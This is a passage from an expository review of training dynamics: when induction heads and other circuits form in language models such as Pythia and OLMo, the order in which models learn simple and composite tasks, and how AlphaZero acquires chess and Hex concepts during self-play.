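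The shared window is less precise than it looks. The six models in the main size comparison, from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, have only 14 or 15 checkpoints each, and the number of training steps doubles from one checkpoint to the next. Induction heads could form at 2.2 billion tokens in one model and 4.2 billion in another and still first appear at the same checkpoint in both.

Besides being transformers, the models all used sequences of 8,192 tokens and, early in training, about a million tokens per step. Models trained on the same dataset saw the text in the same order. The small models' learning rate rose for the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the window. Any of these shared settings could have helped induction heads form at similar points in training.

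### Name-movers and other heads in Pythia

The Pythia models also share their training text and batch size. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tested Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters on four simple tasks. For models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, it also searched each checkpoint for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance on a task.

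One task is to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Another is to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Several kinds of attention head contribute to these tasks, and each kind appeared at a similar point in training in models of different sizes.

| Kind of head | What it does | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
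| Induction | Promotes the token that followed last time | Soon after 2 billion tokens in most models |
| Successor | Promotes the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday" | At about the same time |
| Name-mover | Copies the correct name from earlier in the sentence | 2 to 8 billion tokens |
| Copy suppression | Makes a repeated word less probable | In a similar period, but at varying speeds |

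The models began to do the year task immediately after their induction heads appeared. Name-mover heads appeared while the models were improving on the task with names, or just before.

The models also solved the names task in similar ways. In the 160-million-parameter model, induction heads detect that "John" has already appeared, and other heads use this to steer the name-movers towards "Mary". Copy suppression heads lower the probability of "John". Tigges and colleagues measured how much performance depended on each step, and found that the steps stayed important through the rest of training and at sizes up to 2.8 billion parameters. There were small differences, such as some larger models also using heads that attend to an earlier copy of the current token, which the 160-million-parameter model's circuit did not include.

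The individual heads were much less stable, although performance on the tasks hardly changed. One head in the 160-million-parameter model became a name-mover at about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. The model's main successor head lost its role late in training, just as another head was taking it on.

Larger models didn't always learn faster. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned the names task soonest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion had learning curves more like the 160-million-parameter model's. A developer who relied on the 2.8-billion-parameter model's timing would have expected the skill too early in the two largest models. Tigges and colleagues did not search those two for circuits because of the cost, so it isn't clear whether name-movers also formed late in them.

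### A formula based on batch size and context length

All Pythia models use the same batch size, so the suite can't show whether batch size affects when induction heads form. Aoyama and colleagues varied it by training two-layer GPT-2 models with 50 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, using batches of 4 to 512 sequences and sequences of 4 to 2,048 tokens. They also trained models with 125 and 350 million parameters in several of these set-ups.

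For each model, they plotted the highest prefix-matching score of any head and fitted three straight lines to the curve: a flat start, a steep rise and a plateau. They took the point where the rise begins as the time of formation. Models with sequences of 16 tokens or fewer never formed induction heads. The rest, together with six Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, gave 35 formation times, which fit the formula

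updates to formation = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

An update is one training step, B is the number of sequences in a batch, and C is the context length, the number of tokens in each sequence. The constant e^13.26 is about 574,000.

Pythia has B = 1,024 and C = 2,048, so the formula gives

updates = 574,000 / (13.0 × 113) ≈ 390
tokens = 390 × 1,024 × 2,048 ≈ 0.8 billion

A model with B = 16 and C = 1,024 gets

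updates = 574,000 / (2.79 × 73.5) ≈ 2,800
tokens = 2,800 × 16 × 1,024 ≈ 46 million

The model with small batches needs about seven times as many updates but only about an eighteenth of the text. A larger batch makes each update more useful, but not in proportion to the extra tokens. Doubling B cuts the number of updates by 23% and increases the number of tokens by 55%. Doubling C cuts updates by 35% and increases tokens by 30%.

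The formula omits the number of parameters because adding it made almost no difference (p = 0.966). Its estimated exponent was −0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.130 to 0.125. A model ten times larger could therefore form induction heads up to 26% sooner or 33% later, which is still a small effect compared with that of batch size.

Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986. This overstates the formula's accuracy, because both counts include the number of tokens per update, which ranged from about 500 to 2 million. A stricter test fitted the formula to 28 of the models and predicted the number of updates for the other seven. Across five such splits, the formula explained 77% to 93% of the variation.

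Aoyama and colleagues ran six of the set-ups with three seeds each. The standard deviation between seeds was about 2% to 16% of the number of updates, so the seed matters much less here than for many skills. The formula's errors can be larger. For B = 16 and C = 2,048, it gives about 1,800 updates, but the three runs averaged about 2,900.

That error may come from long contexts. Longer sequences contain more repetition to learn from, but they also make it harder to find the right earlier token. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that this difficulty eventually outweighs the benefit of more repetition, which would make the formula predict formation too early. Olsson and colleagues' results fit this suspicion. For their settings (about 128 sequences of 8,192 tokens), the formula gives about 0.4 billion tokens, well before the observed window. However, the slow rise in the learning rate and a different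 way of defining the window could also explain some of the gap.

### Why models in a suite agree on the date

The formula puts the onset of induction heads in Pythia at 0.8 billion tokens, while Tigges and colleagues found that they appear soon after 2 billion. Part of the difference is that the onset is when the score first starts to rise, whereas Tigges and colleagues describe when the behaviour becomes clear. Pythia's checkpoints also jump from step 512 (1.07 billion tokens) to step 1,000 (2.1 billion), so a rise that starts at 0.8 billion could be slight at step 512 and obvious by step 1,000.

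The equal timing across Pythia is therefore partly due to its developers' choice to train every model with the same batch size and context length. In Meta's OPT family, the 13-billion-parameter model used about eight times as many tokens per step as the smallest model. If both used sequences of the same length, the formula predicts that induction heads would form after 3.7 times as many tokens in the larger model.

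A small model can help predict when a larger one will form induction heads, as long as it trains with the larger model's batch size and context length. If it trains with small batches instead, the prediction could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

The prediction would also apply only to the heads' attention, and the model's accuracy can improve later. Aoyama and colleagues fitted the same kind of formula to accuracy, measured as how often the model's top prediction in the repeated sequence is correct. For Pythia's settings, this formula gives about 450 updates, only slightly after the heads' onset. For B = 16 and C = 1,024, it gives about 9,200, more than three times the number for the heads' onset.

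This may help explain why Baherwani and colleagues, who measured the models' answers, found that larger Pythia models learned earlier how to continue a repeated sequence.

Forming induction heads earlier isn't always better. With the total text fixed at a billion tokens, increasing the batch from 4 to 64 sequences lowered the final loss, but increasing it further raised the loss again.

### How much repetition the text needs

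Induction heads form only if the training text is repetitive enough. Aoyama and colleagues filtered their web text to vary the share of passages that contained a repeated pair of tokens. With more repetition, prefix-matching scores rose faster and ended higher, but the onset did not change significantly.

They then generated artificial text to control two quantities separately. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the sequence. Reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 4/10. The second A is followed by B again and the second E by F again, but the second B is followed by E instead of C, and nothing follows the second F. The reliability is therefore 2/4.

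Across 60 models, the best head reached a score of about 0.5 when

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

The scores were higher above this line, which is at a reliability of about 37% if 10% of tokens are repeats and 16% if 90% are. Reliability matters more than frequency because a model gains little from looking back if the earlier pair seldom recurs.

The line does not hold exactly for natural text. In 1,024-token sequences from the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, frequency is about 46% and reliability about 14%. At that frequency, the line is at 21% reliability, yet their models still formed induction heads. The artificial sequences had only 64 tokens and a smaller vocabulary, which may explain the mismatch. The Pile, Pythia's training text, is much more repetitive, with a frequency of 67% and a reliability of 54%. Two suites trained on different text with otherwise identical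 settings could therefore differ in how strong their induction heads become.

### Other seeds and architectures

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) compares four seeds of a transformer with 3 million parameters and two attention layers. Hoogland and colleagues (2025) had already divided this model's training into stages. In the seed that Wang and colleagues describe in most detail, the first stage ends at step 900, and the induction circuit forms during the third and fourth stages, which end at steps 9,000 and 17,500. Training continues to about step 50,000.

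Wang and colleagues studied what each head contributes by measuring whether small random changes to its weights that raise the model's overall loss also tend to raise or lower the loss on a particular token. With 16 heads, this gives 16 numbers for each token in its context. They mapped the tokens so that those with similar numbers were close together. Tokens that complete a repeated pair separated from the rest as the induction circuit formed. The maps also showed a previously unnoticed group of spaces and line breaks.

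The maps developed in much the same way in all four seeds, with some differences. This is good evidence that the seeds developed similar internal structure, but it isn't a measure of how far apart in training that structure appeared. Aoyama and colleagues' repeated runs are more informative about timing.

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) compared three larger models, Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its weights for each token, about 1 billion out of 7 billion. Xu counted a head as an induction head if its attention to the correct token was at least 50 times its typical attention to other positions. The table shows when each model first had at least three such heads.

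| Model | Previous checkpoint tested | First checkpoint with three induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 1.1 billion tokens | 6.3 billion tokens |
| OLMo 1B | 10 billion | 23 billion |
| OLMoE | None | 20 billion |

These dates are upper limits. In a separate test at 2.1 billion tokens, Pythia 1B already had a head with 125 times the typical attention. OLMo had two of its final three induction heads by 10 billion tokens. OLMoE's developers released no checkpoint before 20 billion tokens, so its heads could have formed earlier. The comparison can't show whether architecture changes the timing, partly because the models also differ in their training text and, for OLMoE, in the number of tokens per step.

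The order of two developments is easier to compare. Later in training, many heads become attention sinks, directing most of their attention to the first token regardless of the text. All three models had induction heads well before half of their heads were sinks. They reached that halfway mark by 264 billion tokens in OLMo, 300 billion in Pythia and 419 billion in OLMoE. The share of sinks jumped from 7% to 70% between two checkpoints in OLMo but grew gradually in the other two models. If the cut-off is lowered to 10% of heads, Pythia reached both milestones at the same checkpoint, so its order depends partly on the threshold. The comparison also includes only one training run per model.

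As in Tigges and colleagues' experiments, the heads that performed induction changed during training. Xu compared each model's first set of induction heads with its final set and found that only about a third of the heads in either set were in both. In OLMo, the overlap was small because new heads joined. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads fell from 165 and 156 times the typical attention to 3 times and 1 time by the end.

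Pythia's former induction heads had become attention sinks, and removing them at the end of training no longer hurt the model's ability to complete repeated pairs. One of OLMoE's strongest early induction heads still contributed. It had switched to finding the earlier copy of the current token, which can help other heads complete the pair. Removing it lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, far more than removing random heads from the same layer did. Accuracy on this artificial test was only about 4% to 5% before the removal, so the model lost most of it.

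## Ninety-one simple tasks across four language model families

Liu and colleagues tested ten language models from four families on 91 simple tasks during training to see whether the models learned skills in the same order. Copying, which induction heads make possible, appeared first. Their hypothesis, which they call the implicit curriculum, is that models learn skills in a stable sequence even though nobody sorts the training text by difficulty, and that they learn combined skills after the parts.

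### The tasks and the models

Fifty-three of the tasks are simple. The other 38 are composite, and most of them chain simple tasks together.

| Task | Input | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | gTpigTHK | gTpigTHK |
| Plurals | child | children |
| Translation | hello | bonjour |
| World knowledge | Afghanistan | Kabul |
| Pronouns | "Alice told Bob that she would be late." Who does "she" refer to? | Alice |
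| Arithmetic | Start with 10, subtract 3, then multiply by 4 | 28 |
| Composite: plural, then capitals | child | CHILDREN |
| Composite: translation, then reversal | hola | olleh |

Some of the simple tasks, such as finding which of five groups of letters breaks a pattern, come from a 1976 set of psychological tests. The model's answer has to match the correct answer exactly.

The models are OLMo-2 with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, OLMo-3 with 7 billion, Pythia with 410 million, 1.4 billion, 2.8 billion and 12 billion, and two 7-billion-parameter models from the LLM360 project, Amber, trained mainly on ordinary text, and Crystal, trained on a mixture with much more code. Liu and colleagues tested about 20 checkpoints per model from at most the first trillion tokens of training (300 billion for Pythia). In the main analysis, they count a task as learned at the first checkpoint where the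 model's accuracy passes 80%.

### The shared order

The models learned the tasks in roughly this order:

1. Copying, and simple questions about pronouns.
2. Changing letters to upper or lower case, and finding a fact in a short passage.
3. Word forms, such as plurals, and simple logic questions.
4. Translation, capital cities and currencies.
5. Arithmetic with several steps, harder reasoning and many of the composite tasks.

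Across all 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between learning orders averaged 0.81. It was 0.93 between OLMo-2 7B and 13B, and lowest, at 0.64, between Pythia 410M and OLMo-2 13B. If learning times were normally distributed and had no ties, two models with a correlation of 0.93 would put a random pair of tasks in the same order about 89% of the time. The figure would be about 73% for a correlation of 0.64 and 50% for unrelated learning orders.

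Model size seems to matter more than family. OLMo-2 1B had a correlation of 0.92 with Pythia 1.4B, which has a different developer and different training data, but only 0.72 with OLMo-2 13B. The table averages the correlations by model size, under four rules for when a task counts as learned. It leaves out Pythia 2.8B, which falls between the two size groups.

| Rule | All pairs | Both 1.4 billion or smaller | Both 7 billion or larger | One of each |
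|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 80% accuracy | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 80% at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Half of the model's own best score | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

This makes it harder to use a small, cheap model to predict the order in which a large one will learn tasks. Under the 80% rule, a developer planning a 13-billion-parameter model would learn more from someone else's 7-billion-parameter model than from their own 1-billion-parameter one. A very small model still shows the broad order, with copying well before translation and translation before multi-step arithmetic, but it doesn't reliably predict which of two neighbouring tasks comes first.

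### What pushes the correlation up or down

The gap between small and large models is much narrower at a threshold of 50%. One likely reason is that small models never reach 80% on many tasks, and Liu and colleagues rank all the tasks a model never learns as tied for last.

Suppose a large model learns ten tasks one after another, and a small model learns only the first four. If the small model learns those four in the same order, Spearman's correlation is 0.89 rather than 1, because the six tasks it never learns are tied for last place. If it learns the four in the opposite order, the correlation is still 0.75. A correlation of 0.75 therefore mostly shows that the tasks the small model learns are among the large model's earliest. Ties for last place lower the highest possible correlation between a small and a large model, but the correlation can still be high when the models disagree about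 the order of the tasks they both learn. Tasks that neither model learns also raise it.

Pythia's shorter training adds to this. An OLMo model can learn a task at 500 billion tokens, but Pythia's training ends before then, so a task that Pythia 12B might have learned with more training counts as never learned.

Agreement was lower when the threshold was set relative to each model's best score. At half of the best score, the correlation between Pythia 1.4B and OLMo-2 13B was only 0.09, and at 80%, the average over all pairs was 0.50. Low best scores in the weaker models probably explain part of the drop, but the drop was uneven. At half of the best score, the Pythia models still averaged 0.81 with one another, but only 0.38 with the OLMo-2 models. All the Pythia models saw the same text in the same order, which may have given them similar small gains on tasks they were far from mastering.

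The checkpoints are also far apart. Liu and colleagues give a spacing of roughly 20 billion tokens, and 20 checkpoints spread evenly over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart. Induction heads form within the first few billion tokens in Pythia, so several of the earliest skills may already be present at the first checkpoint. Skills that first appear at the same checkpoint are tied, and ties can raise a correlation as well as lower it. Suppose one model learns four tasks in the order A, B, C, D and another learns them in the order B, A, D, C. The correlation is 0.6, but it would be measured as 1 if both models learned A and B between the same two checkpoints and C and D between a later pair.

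Some of the tests are short enough to pass by luck. Three of the logic tasks have 12 questions each, and a model that guessed independently between "true" and "false" at 20 checkpoints would score at least 80% at one or more of them about 32% of the time. Lucky passes should lower the correlation, but requiring three passing checkpoints in a row, which makes lucky passes rarer, lowered it slightly further. At a 50% threshold, guessing is enough for every model to pass these tests early, which could partly explain why agreement looks best there.

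All 45 correlations are far too high to be due to chance, but the tasks overlap a lot. For example, translating "hello" into French in capitals is almost the same task as translating it in lower case, so the 91 tasks give less information than 91 unrelated ones would.

A more serious gap is that each model was trained only once, so there is no measure of agreement between seeds to compare with the 0.81. *Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026) comes close to providing a baseline. They trained a 254-million-parameter transformer four times on about 100 billion tokens of web text. One run started from random weights. The other three started from weights already trained on artificial data (logical derivations, nested brackets, or sorting and set operations).

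Cheng and colleagues then tested the four models on 17 tasks, mostly from the same suite. The correlations between their learning orders ranged from 0.56 to 0.90, overall no higher than those between different families. But each comparison covers only 10 to 15 tasks, so the true value behind a measured 0.56 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The models differed more clearly in how soon they learned the tasks than in the order. The model that began with logical derivations reached an average accuracy of 80% after 36 billion fewer tokens of web text than the one that began with random weights.

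### Changing the mixture of training data

Amber and Crystal are the same size but were trained on very different text, and their learning orders had a correlation of 0.87. The models also differ in other ways, so Wang and colleagues, who fit S-shaped curves to the loss on single tokens, ran a test that changed only the data.

Wang and colleagues used artificial arithmetic problems whose answers wrap around after 22, as hours do after 12. The problems come in ten lengths, and longer ones are harder. One model was trained on equal shares of every length, and the other on shares proportional to 1 / length², so problems of length 1 made up about 65% of its data and those of length 10 about 0.6%. For each of the 5,955 test problems whose learning times fell within the recorded part of both runs, they counted how many of the others each model had learned before it.

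The two sets of counts had a correlation of 0.87. The comparison leaves out unlearned problems, which could inflate the correlation by sharing last place in both sets. The overall order was stable, but individual problems changed position, and later ones moved more. This is a problem for forecasting, because developers most need to predict the later ones.

The test was also fairly weak, because the second mixture contained more of the short problems, which models learn first anyway, and so reinforced the usual order. Making the longest problems the most common would show whether models still learn in that order.

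The same study also reports results on ordinary text for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens. On average, the model learned tokens in books, papers and general web pages first, then those in mathematics and factual material, and then those in reasoning problems, question-and-answer text and code. It learned common tokens before rare ones and short-range predictions before long-range ones, as Chang, Tu and Bergen found in GPT-2.

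Wang and colleagues use these learning times to explain why the overall loss falls so smoothly. The drops in loss on single tokens have nearly the same shape when lined up by their centres, so how fast the average loss falls depends mostly on how many tokens the model is learning at that moment. That number is large early in training and shrinks steadily, which makes the average loss curve smooth.

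They also tested whether learning times from one run are useful for later training. In the arithmetic task, they went back to a checkpoint and gave extra weight to problems with a particular learning time. Learning sped up most when those were problems that the original run had learned soon after that checkpoint, so the problems that helped had later learning times as training advanced. Extra weight on problems that the original run learned much later did not help. When they replaced the answers with wrong ones for some of the problems that the original run never learned, the loss barely changed over the next 10,000 steps.

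The gain was smaller on ordinary text. The validation loss of a 290-million-parameter model fell 11% faster when training gave more weight to passages whose tokens the model was due to learn in the next stretch.

### Do the parts come before the whole?

The implicit curriculum hypothesis predicts that a model won't learn to turn "child" into "CHILDREN" before it has learned both to form plurals and to capitalize words. Liu and colleagues tested this in 76 cases. In 54 (71%), the model learned the composite task no earlier than either part. In 19 it learned the composite task before one part, which they call a weak inversion, and in 3 it learned it before both, a strong inversion. If the three learning times were in random order with no ties, each outcome would occur a third of the time.

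The 71% figure somewhat overstates the support for the hypothesis, because "no earlier" includes ties, which are common with so few checkpoints, and composite tasks that the model never learned. Many tasks that involve spelling a word backwards stayed at or near zero throughout training, so they count in favour of the hypothesis without testing it.

The scoring also favours the appearance that models learn the parts before the whole. If a model gets plurals right 88% of the time and capitals right 88% of the time, with independent errors, it will get both right only 77% of the time. It then passes the 80% threshold on each part but not on the combined task, even if it learned to combine them at the same time.

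The inversions may reflect the test items more than how models combine skills. All three strong inversions involve giving the first letter of something. The simple version can use a whole sentence, such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composite versions use single words, as in turning "afghanistan" into "A", which may well be easier. Some composites also have shortcuts. In one, the task is to give the first letter of the Spanish for "hello", which is "h" in both languages, so a model can get it right without translating.

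Liu and colleagues caution that they built the dependencies into the tasks, and that a model may break the same task down differently. Arithmetic is a clear example.

### Addition from left to right

In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with about 10 million parameters to add four numbers between 0 and 999, and tracked the errors in each digit of the answer. The models learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the units. They learned the digits in this order even when they had to write the answer backwards, with the units first. People learn to add long numbers starting from the units, because the units column determines what to carry into the tens.

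Zhao and colleagues' proposed explanation is that a model first learns what it can predict about the answer from single digits. A high first digit in any of the four numbers makes a large total more likely, so that digit alone helps predict the thousands digit. A single units digit doesn't help predict the last digit of the answer, because the other three units digits could make it anything.

That changes once the model can estimate the carry, because each digit then gives some information about the answer. Suppose the units column carries 3 into the tens, so the four units digits add up to between 30 and 36. If one of them is 3, the other three must all be 9, so the sum is 30 and the answer ends in 0. If one of them is 9, the answer could end in anything from 0 to 6. A model becomes able to estimate the carry by learning the column to the left.

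To test this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one. The models then failed to learn the other three digits, even after hundreds of thousands of steps. Random labels might have disrupted training in general, so they also trained models on correct answers without penalizing errors in the thousands digit. The error rate on the other digits stayed at about 90%, the level of guessing. The models therefore had to learn the thousands digit to learn the lower ones, the opposite of the schoolbook method, which starts with the units.

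Other tasks had no clear sequence. When multiplying a long number by a single digit, the models learned the digits of the answer from both ends inwards. When comparing two four-digit numbers, they learned several sub-skills at once, and these interfered with one another. While they were learning to answer "equal", they temporarily got worse at comparing numbers that differed only in the thousands digit.

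The order for addition was the same across seeds, in models with 20 and 100 million parameters, and in a pretrained 1-billion-parameter Pythia model that Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned on the task. A developer who predicted the order from the way people add would get it backwards, but could find the correct order by training a very small model.

School mathematics as a whole seems to follow the human order more closely. In *MathCAMPS*, Mishra, Poesia and colleagues (2024) tested checkpoints of Pythia 12B on 4,900 generated problems covering 44 skills from the American curriculum for kindergarten to eighth grade. According to Liu and colleagues, a 2025 version of the work found that skills emerged in an order correlated with the curriculum, even though the training text was in random order.

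The match is unlikely to be exact. The finished models that Mishra and colleagues tested averaged 91% on first-grade problems and 38% on eighth-grade ones, but they did better on sixth-grade problems (78%) than on fourth-grade (70%) or fifth-grade ones (59%). If models learn easier problems first, they should learn some sixth-grade skills before some fourth- and fifth-grade ones.

### Predicting a learning curve from inside the model

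Liu and colleagues also asked whether a model's internal representations reveal when it learned a task. They tried to reconstruct the accuracy curve of a composite task without using any of its scores:

1. They gave the model prompts for each task and kept those it answered correctly. They averaged its internal state at the point where it begins to answer, which gives one list of numbers, or vector, per task.
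2. They measured how similar each pair of tasks is from the distance between their vectors:

   similarity = exp(−distance² / 2σ²)

This is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart. The constant σ sets how quickly it falls.
3. They set one composite task aside and used the similarities to weight every other task by kernel ridge regression, which generally gives the most weight to the tasks closest to the one set aside.
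4. They predicted that task's accuracy at each point in training as the weighted sum of the other tasks' accuracies at that point.

In an invented example with two neighbouring tasks, the weights might be 0.7 and 0.3. If the model scores 40% and 60% on those tasks at some checkpoint, the prediction for the missing task is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 60 = 46%.

Across 26 composite tasks, the average R² between the predicted and actual curves ranged from 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model, and the average error ranged from about 7 to 20 percentage points. The OLMo-2 7B prediction had an R² of 0.99 for translating French into English capitals, but 0.51 for translating English into French capitals.

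R² here is the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves, which is a lenient measure. A prediction that rises steadily from 0% to 40% would score a perfect 1 against a curve that rises steadily from 20% to 100%, despite being 20 to 60 points too low. Most accuracy curves rise during training, so even an unrelated task's curve might score fairly well. Using the plain average of all the other curves as a baseline would show how much the vectors improve the predictions.

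Much of the accuracy seems to come from near-duplicate tasks, such as using the curve for plurals in capitals to predict the curve for plurals in lower case. When Liu and colleagues allowed only simple tasks as neighbours, the average R² across models fell only from 0.75 to 0.69, but the average error rose from about 10 to 24 percentage points. The predicted curves had roughly the right shape but were at the wrong height. They take this as a sign that composite tasks share something that their parts lack, perhaps the need to combine two steps.

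The method can estimate an unmeasured curve, but it can't yet forecast a new skill. The vectors come from correct answers, so the model must already get the task right at least some of the time. A forecast would need vectors from one model to predict the curves of another, but Liu and colleagues made predictions for each model separately.

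## Chess, Hex and other games learned by self-play

A network that learns a game by self-play trains on games it plays against itself, so an early difference between two runs can change the data each one learns from next. An image classifier trains on the same pictures whatever it has learned so far.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess, Go and shogi, repeats a loop of four steps:

1. A network takes a position and gives every move a probability, called the prior. It also predicts the result of the game on a scale from −1 to 1.
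2. A tree search uses these outputs to look ahead and arrives at better move probabilities.
3. AlphaZero plays against itself using the search and stores the positions.
4. Training moves the prior towards the search's probabilities and the predicted result towards the actual one.

Apart from a small penalty on large weights, the loss for one position is

loss = (result − predicted result)² − Σ search probability × log prior, summed over the moves

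Chance can build up in self-play. Suppose a position has two equally good replies, A and B. An agent starts with one imaginary game of each and plays A with a probability equal to A's share of the games so far. That share settles down in every run, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%. If the agent instead chooses each reply with a probability proportional to the square of its count, it eventually plays only one of them, and luck in the first few games largely decides which.

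Self-play also has features that could make runs more alike. The opponent is always about as strong as the agent, so the games get harder as the agent improves. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes this as a natural curriculum. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) shows that when an agent controls its own future data, it can end up learning one thing at a time, with plateaus in between, even where learning several things in parallel would be better.

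### When chess concepts appear

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained AlphaZero for a million steps and probed its checkpoints to find out when it learns what human players know. They defined a concept as a function that assigns each position a number, such as the difference in pawns or the king-safety score from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program. For each layer of each checkpoint, they fitted a probe, a weighted sum of the network's internal values, to the concept's scores on up to 100,000 positions from human games, then tested it on 30,000 other positions.

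For many concepts, the probes did badly until about step 32,000 and then improved quickly. Probes on the raw board or on an untrained network also did badly, so the improvement came from training.

A probe shows that information is present in the network, but not that AlphaZero uses it. McGrath and colleagues therefore also tried to reproduce the network's predicted result from six Stockfish scores:

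predicted result ≈ tanh(w₁ × material + w₂ × space + w₃ × mobility + ... + constant)

Material is the value of the pieces on the board, space is control of territory, and mobility is how freely the pieces can move. Tanh keeps the output between −1 and 1. The weights show how closely the network's evaluation follows each concept.

The weights of material and space were the first to differ clearly from zero, by step 2,000. Material's weight grew mostly between steps 10,000 and 30,000. The weights of king safety, threats and mobility became detectable only after step 8,000 and grew substantially only from step 32,000. It took about 128,000 steps for the relative values of the pieces to approach those that human players use. A sixth concept, imbalance, was readable in the network's early layers but had almost no weight in its evaluation of positions.

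These weights are averages over three seeds, so they support an average order but don't show that every seed followed it. The test for a nonzero weight also detects concepts with large effects sooner, because a small effect takes longer to stand out from the noise even if the network began to learn both concepts at the same time. This bias doesn't explain the later growth at step 32,000 as easily.

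Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and one of the researchers, found a similar order by studying games between four checkpoints of a single run before he saw the other results. At step 16,000, AlphaZero valued pieces only crudely and lost material in exchanges. By step 32,000 it valued them well, and it won all 100 games against the earlier version. By step 64,000 it had improved mainly in king safety, and by step 128,000 it was much better at judging which attacks would succeed.

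McGrath and colleagues also applied the probes to a second run with a different seed and published the plots in a supplement. Probes can only find concepts that someone has already defined, so the learning order they show is incomplete. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) used AlphaZero's training history to look for concepts that human players lack.

### Openings that depend on the seed

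White has 20 possible first moves, and an untrained AlphaZero network gives them nearly equal probabilities. These probabilities barely changed for the first 25,000 training steps. Between steps 25,000 and 60,000, AlphaZero rapidly adopted the two most popular human first moves, which advance the king's or queen's pawn two squares. Over the same period, the combined probability of four standard replies to the king's pawn move rose from 20% to 80%. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network had to learn about material and mobility before it could recognize a good opening, but they show only that this learning and the shift in openings happen at about the same time.

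AlphaZero's first moves became less varied as it improved, whereas first moves in human games became more varied over time. The entropy of AlphaZero's first move, a measure of variety, fell from 4.32 bits (equivalent to 20 equally likely moves) to an average of 2.86 bits across seeds (about seven moves). In recorded human games, entropy rose from 0.33 bits before 1800 to 1.87 bits in top-level play at the end of the twentieth century. The comparison is uneven because AlphaZero's record includes its time as a beginner, while the human record mostly covers fairly expert players.

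Different runs also settled on different openings. In the Ruy Lopez, White's third move brings out a bishop. Black can reply by developing a knight (the Berlin defence) or by challenging the bishop with a pawn. Many experts consider the two replies equally good. The table shows the probability the network assigned to each reply after a million steps.

| Reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
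| Knight (Berlin defence) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |

Each run strongly preferred one reply, as in the example with A and B. In the run that McGrath and colleagues plot in detail, the preference formed by about step 100,000. If the replies really are equally good, the results of games give an agent little reason to abandon the one it comes to prefer. Someone who had watched one run could have predicted roughly when the next would adopt standard openings, but not which reply it would choose. Two of the four runs preferred the Berlin defence, but with so few runs, the true share could be anywhere from 7% to 93%.

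Runs may differ less in other games. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) compared five self-play runs with different random seeds in a game where players give one another hints. The runs agreed closely on common types of play, and the largest differences were all in types that made up less than 1% of plays. The comparison covers only how the agents played after training, so it doesn't show whether they learned in the same order.

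### Hex: using a pattern before representing it

In Hex, two players take turns filling cells on a board of hexagons, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Players learn to recognize useful patterns such as the bridge, in which two pieces have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one, the player can connect the pieces by filling the other.

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, tested when an AlphaZero agent learned nine such concepts. They used two kinds of test on about 20 checkpoints:

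- Probes tried to detect each concept from the agent's internal values. As a control, the researchers moved every cell to a new position, in the same way on every board, which kept the information but made the patterns meaningless.
- Behavioural tests put the agent in positions where it could win only by using the concept. For two concepts about wasted moves, they checked whether it avoided the useless cells.

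The agent began to pass the behavioural tests about halfway through training, before the probes began to improve. This is probably because the search can find the winning reply in a bridge by looking ahead, even if the network doesn't recognize the pattern, and training then moves the network towards the move the search found. Consistent with this, the agent's pass rate rose earlier with the search than with the network's prior alone.

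The gap between use and representation may partly come from the tests. Lovering and colleagues date the start of learning to a 5% rise above baseline, but that rise may not reflect the same amount of learning in wins as in probe accuracy. The behavioural tests also use positions where the game is nearly decided, which are the easiest for a search to solve. Patterns that affect the result only many moves later might show a smaller gap, or none.

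Unlike in chess, the network learned Hex concepts in no obvious order. It learned which cells are neighbours at about the same time as it learned larger patterns, even though those patterns are made of neighbouring cells. Lovering and colleagues conclude that simple and complex concepts develop in parallel. However, they acknowledge that an agent could pass all the tests for winning patterns by learning to interrupt an opponent's nearly finished chain. The concepts may therefore seem to develop together because the tests partly measure one skill.

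The agent may never learn some things because it doesn't need them. At the end of training, it still played useless cells in about a quarter of the relevant tests. Once a win is secured, a wasted move doesn't reduce the reward, because the reward doesn't depend on how quickly the agent wins.

### Larger agents and common positions

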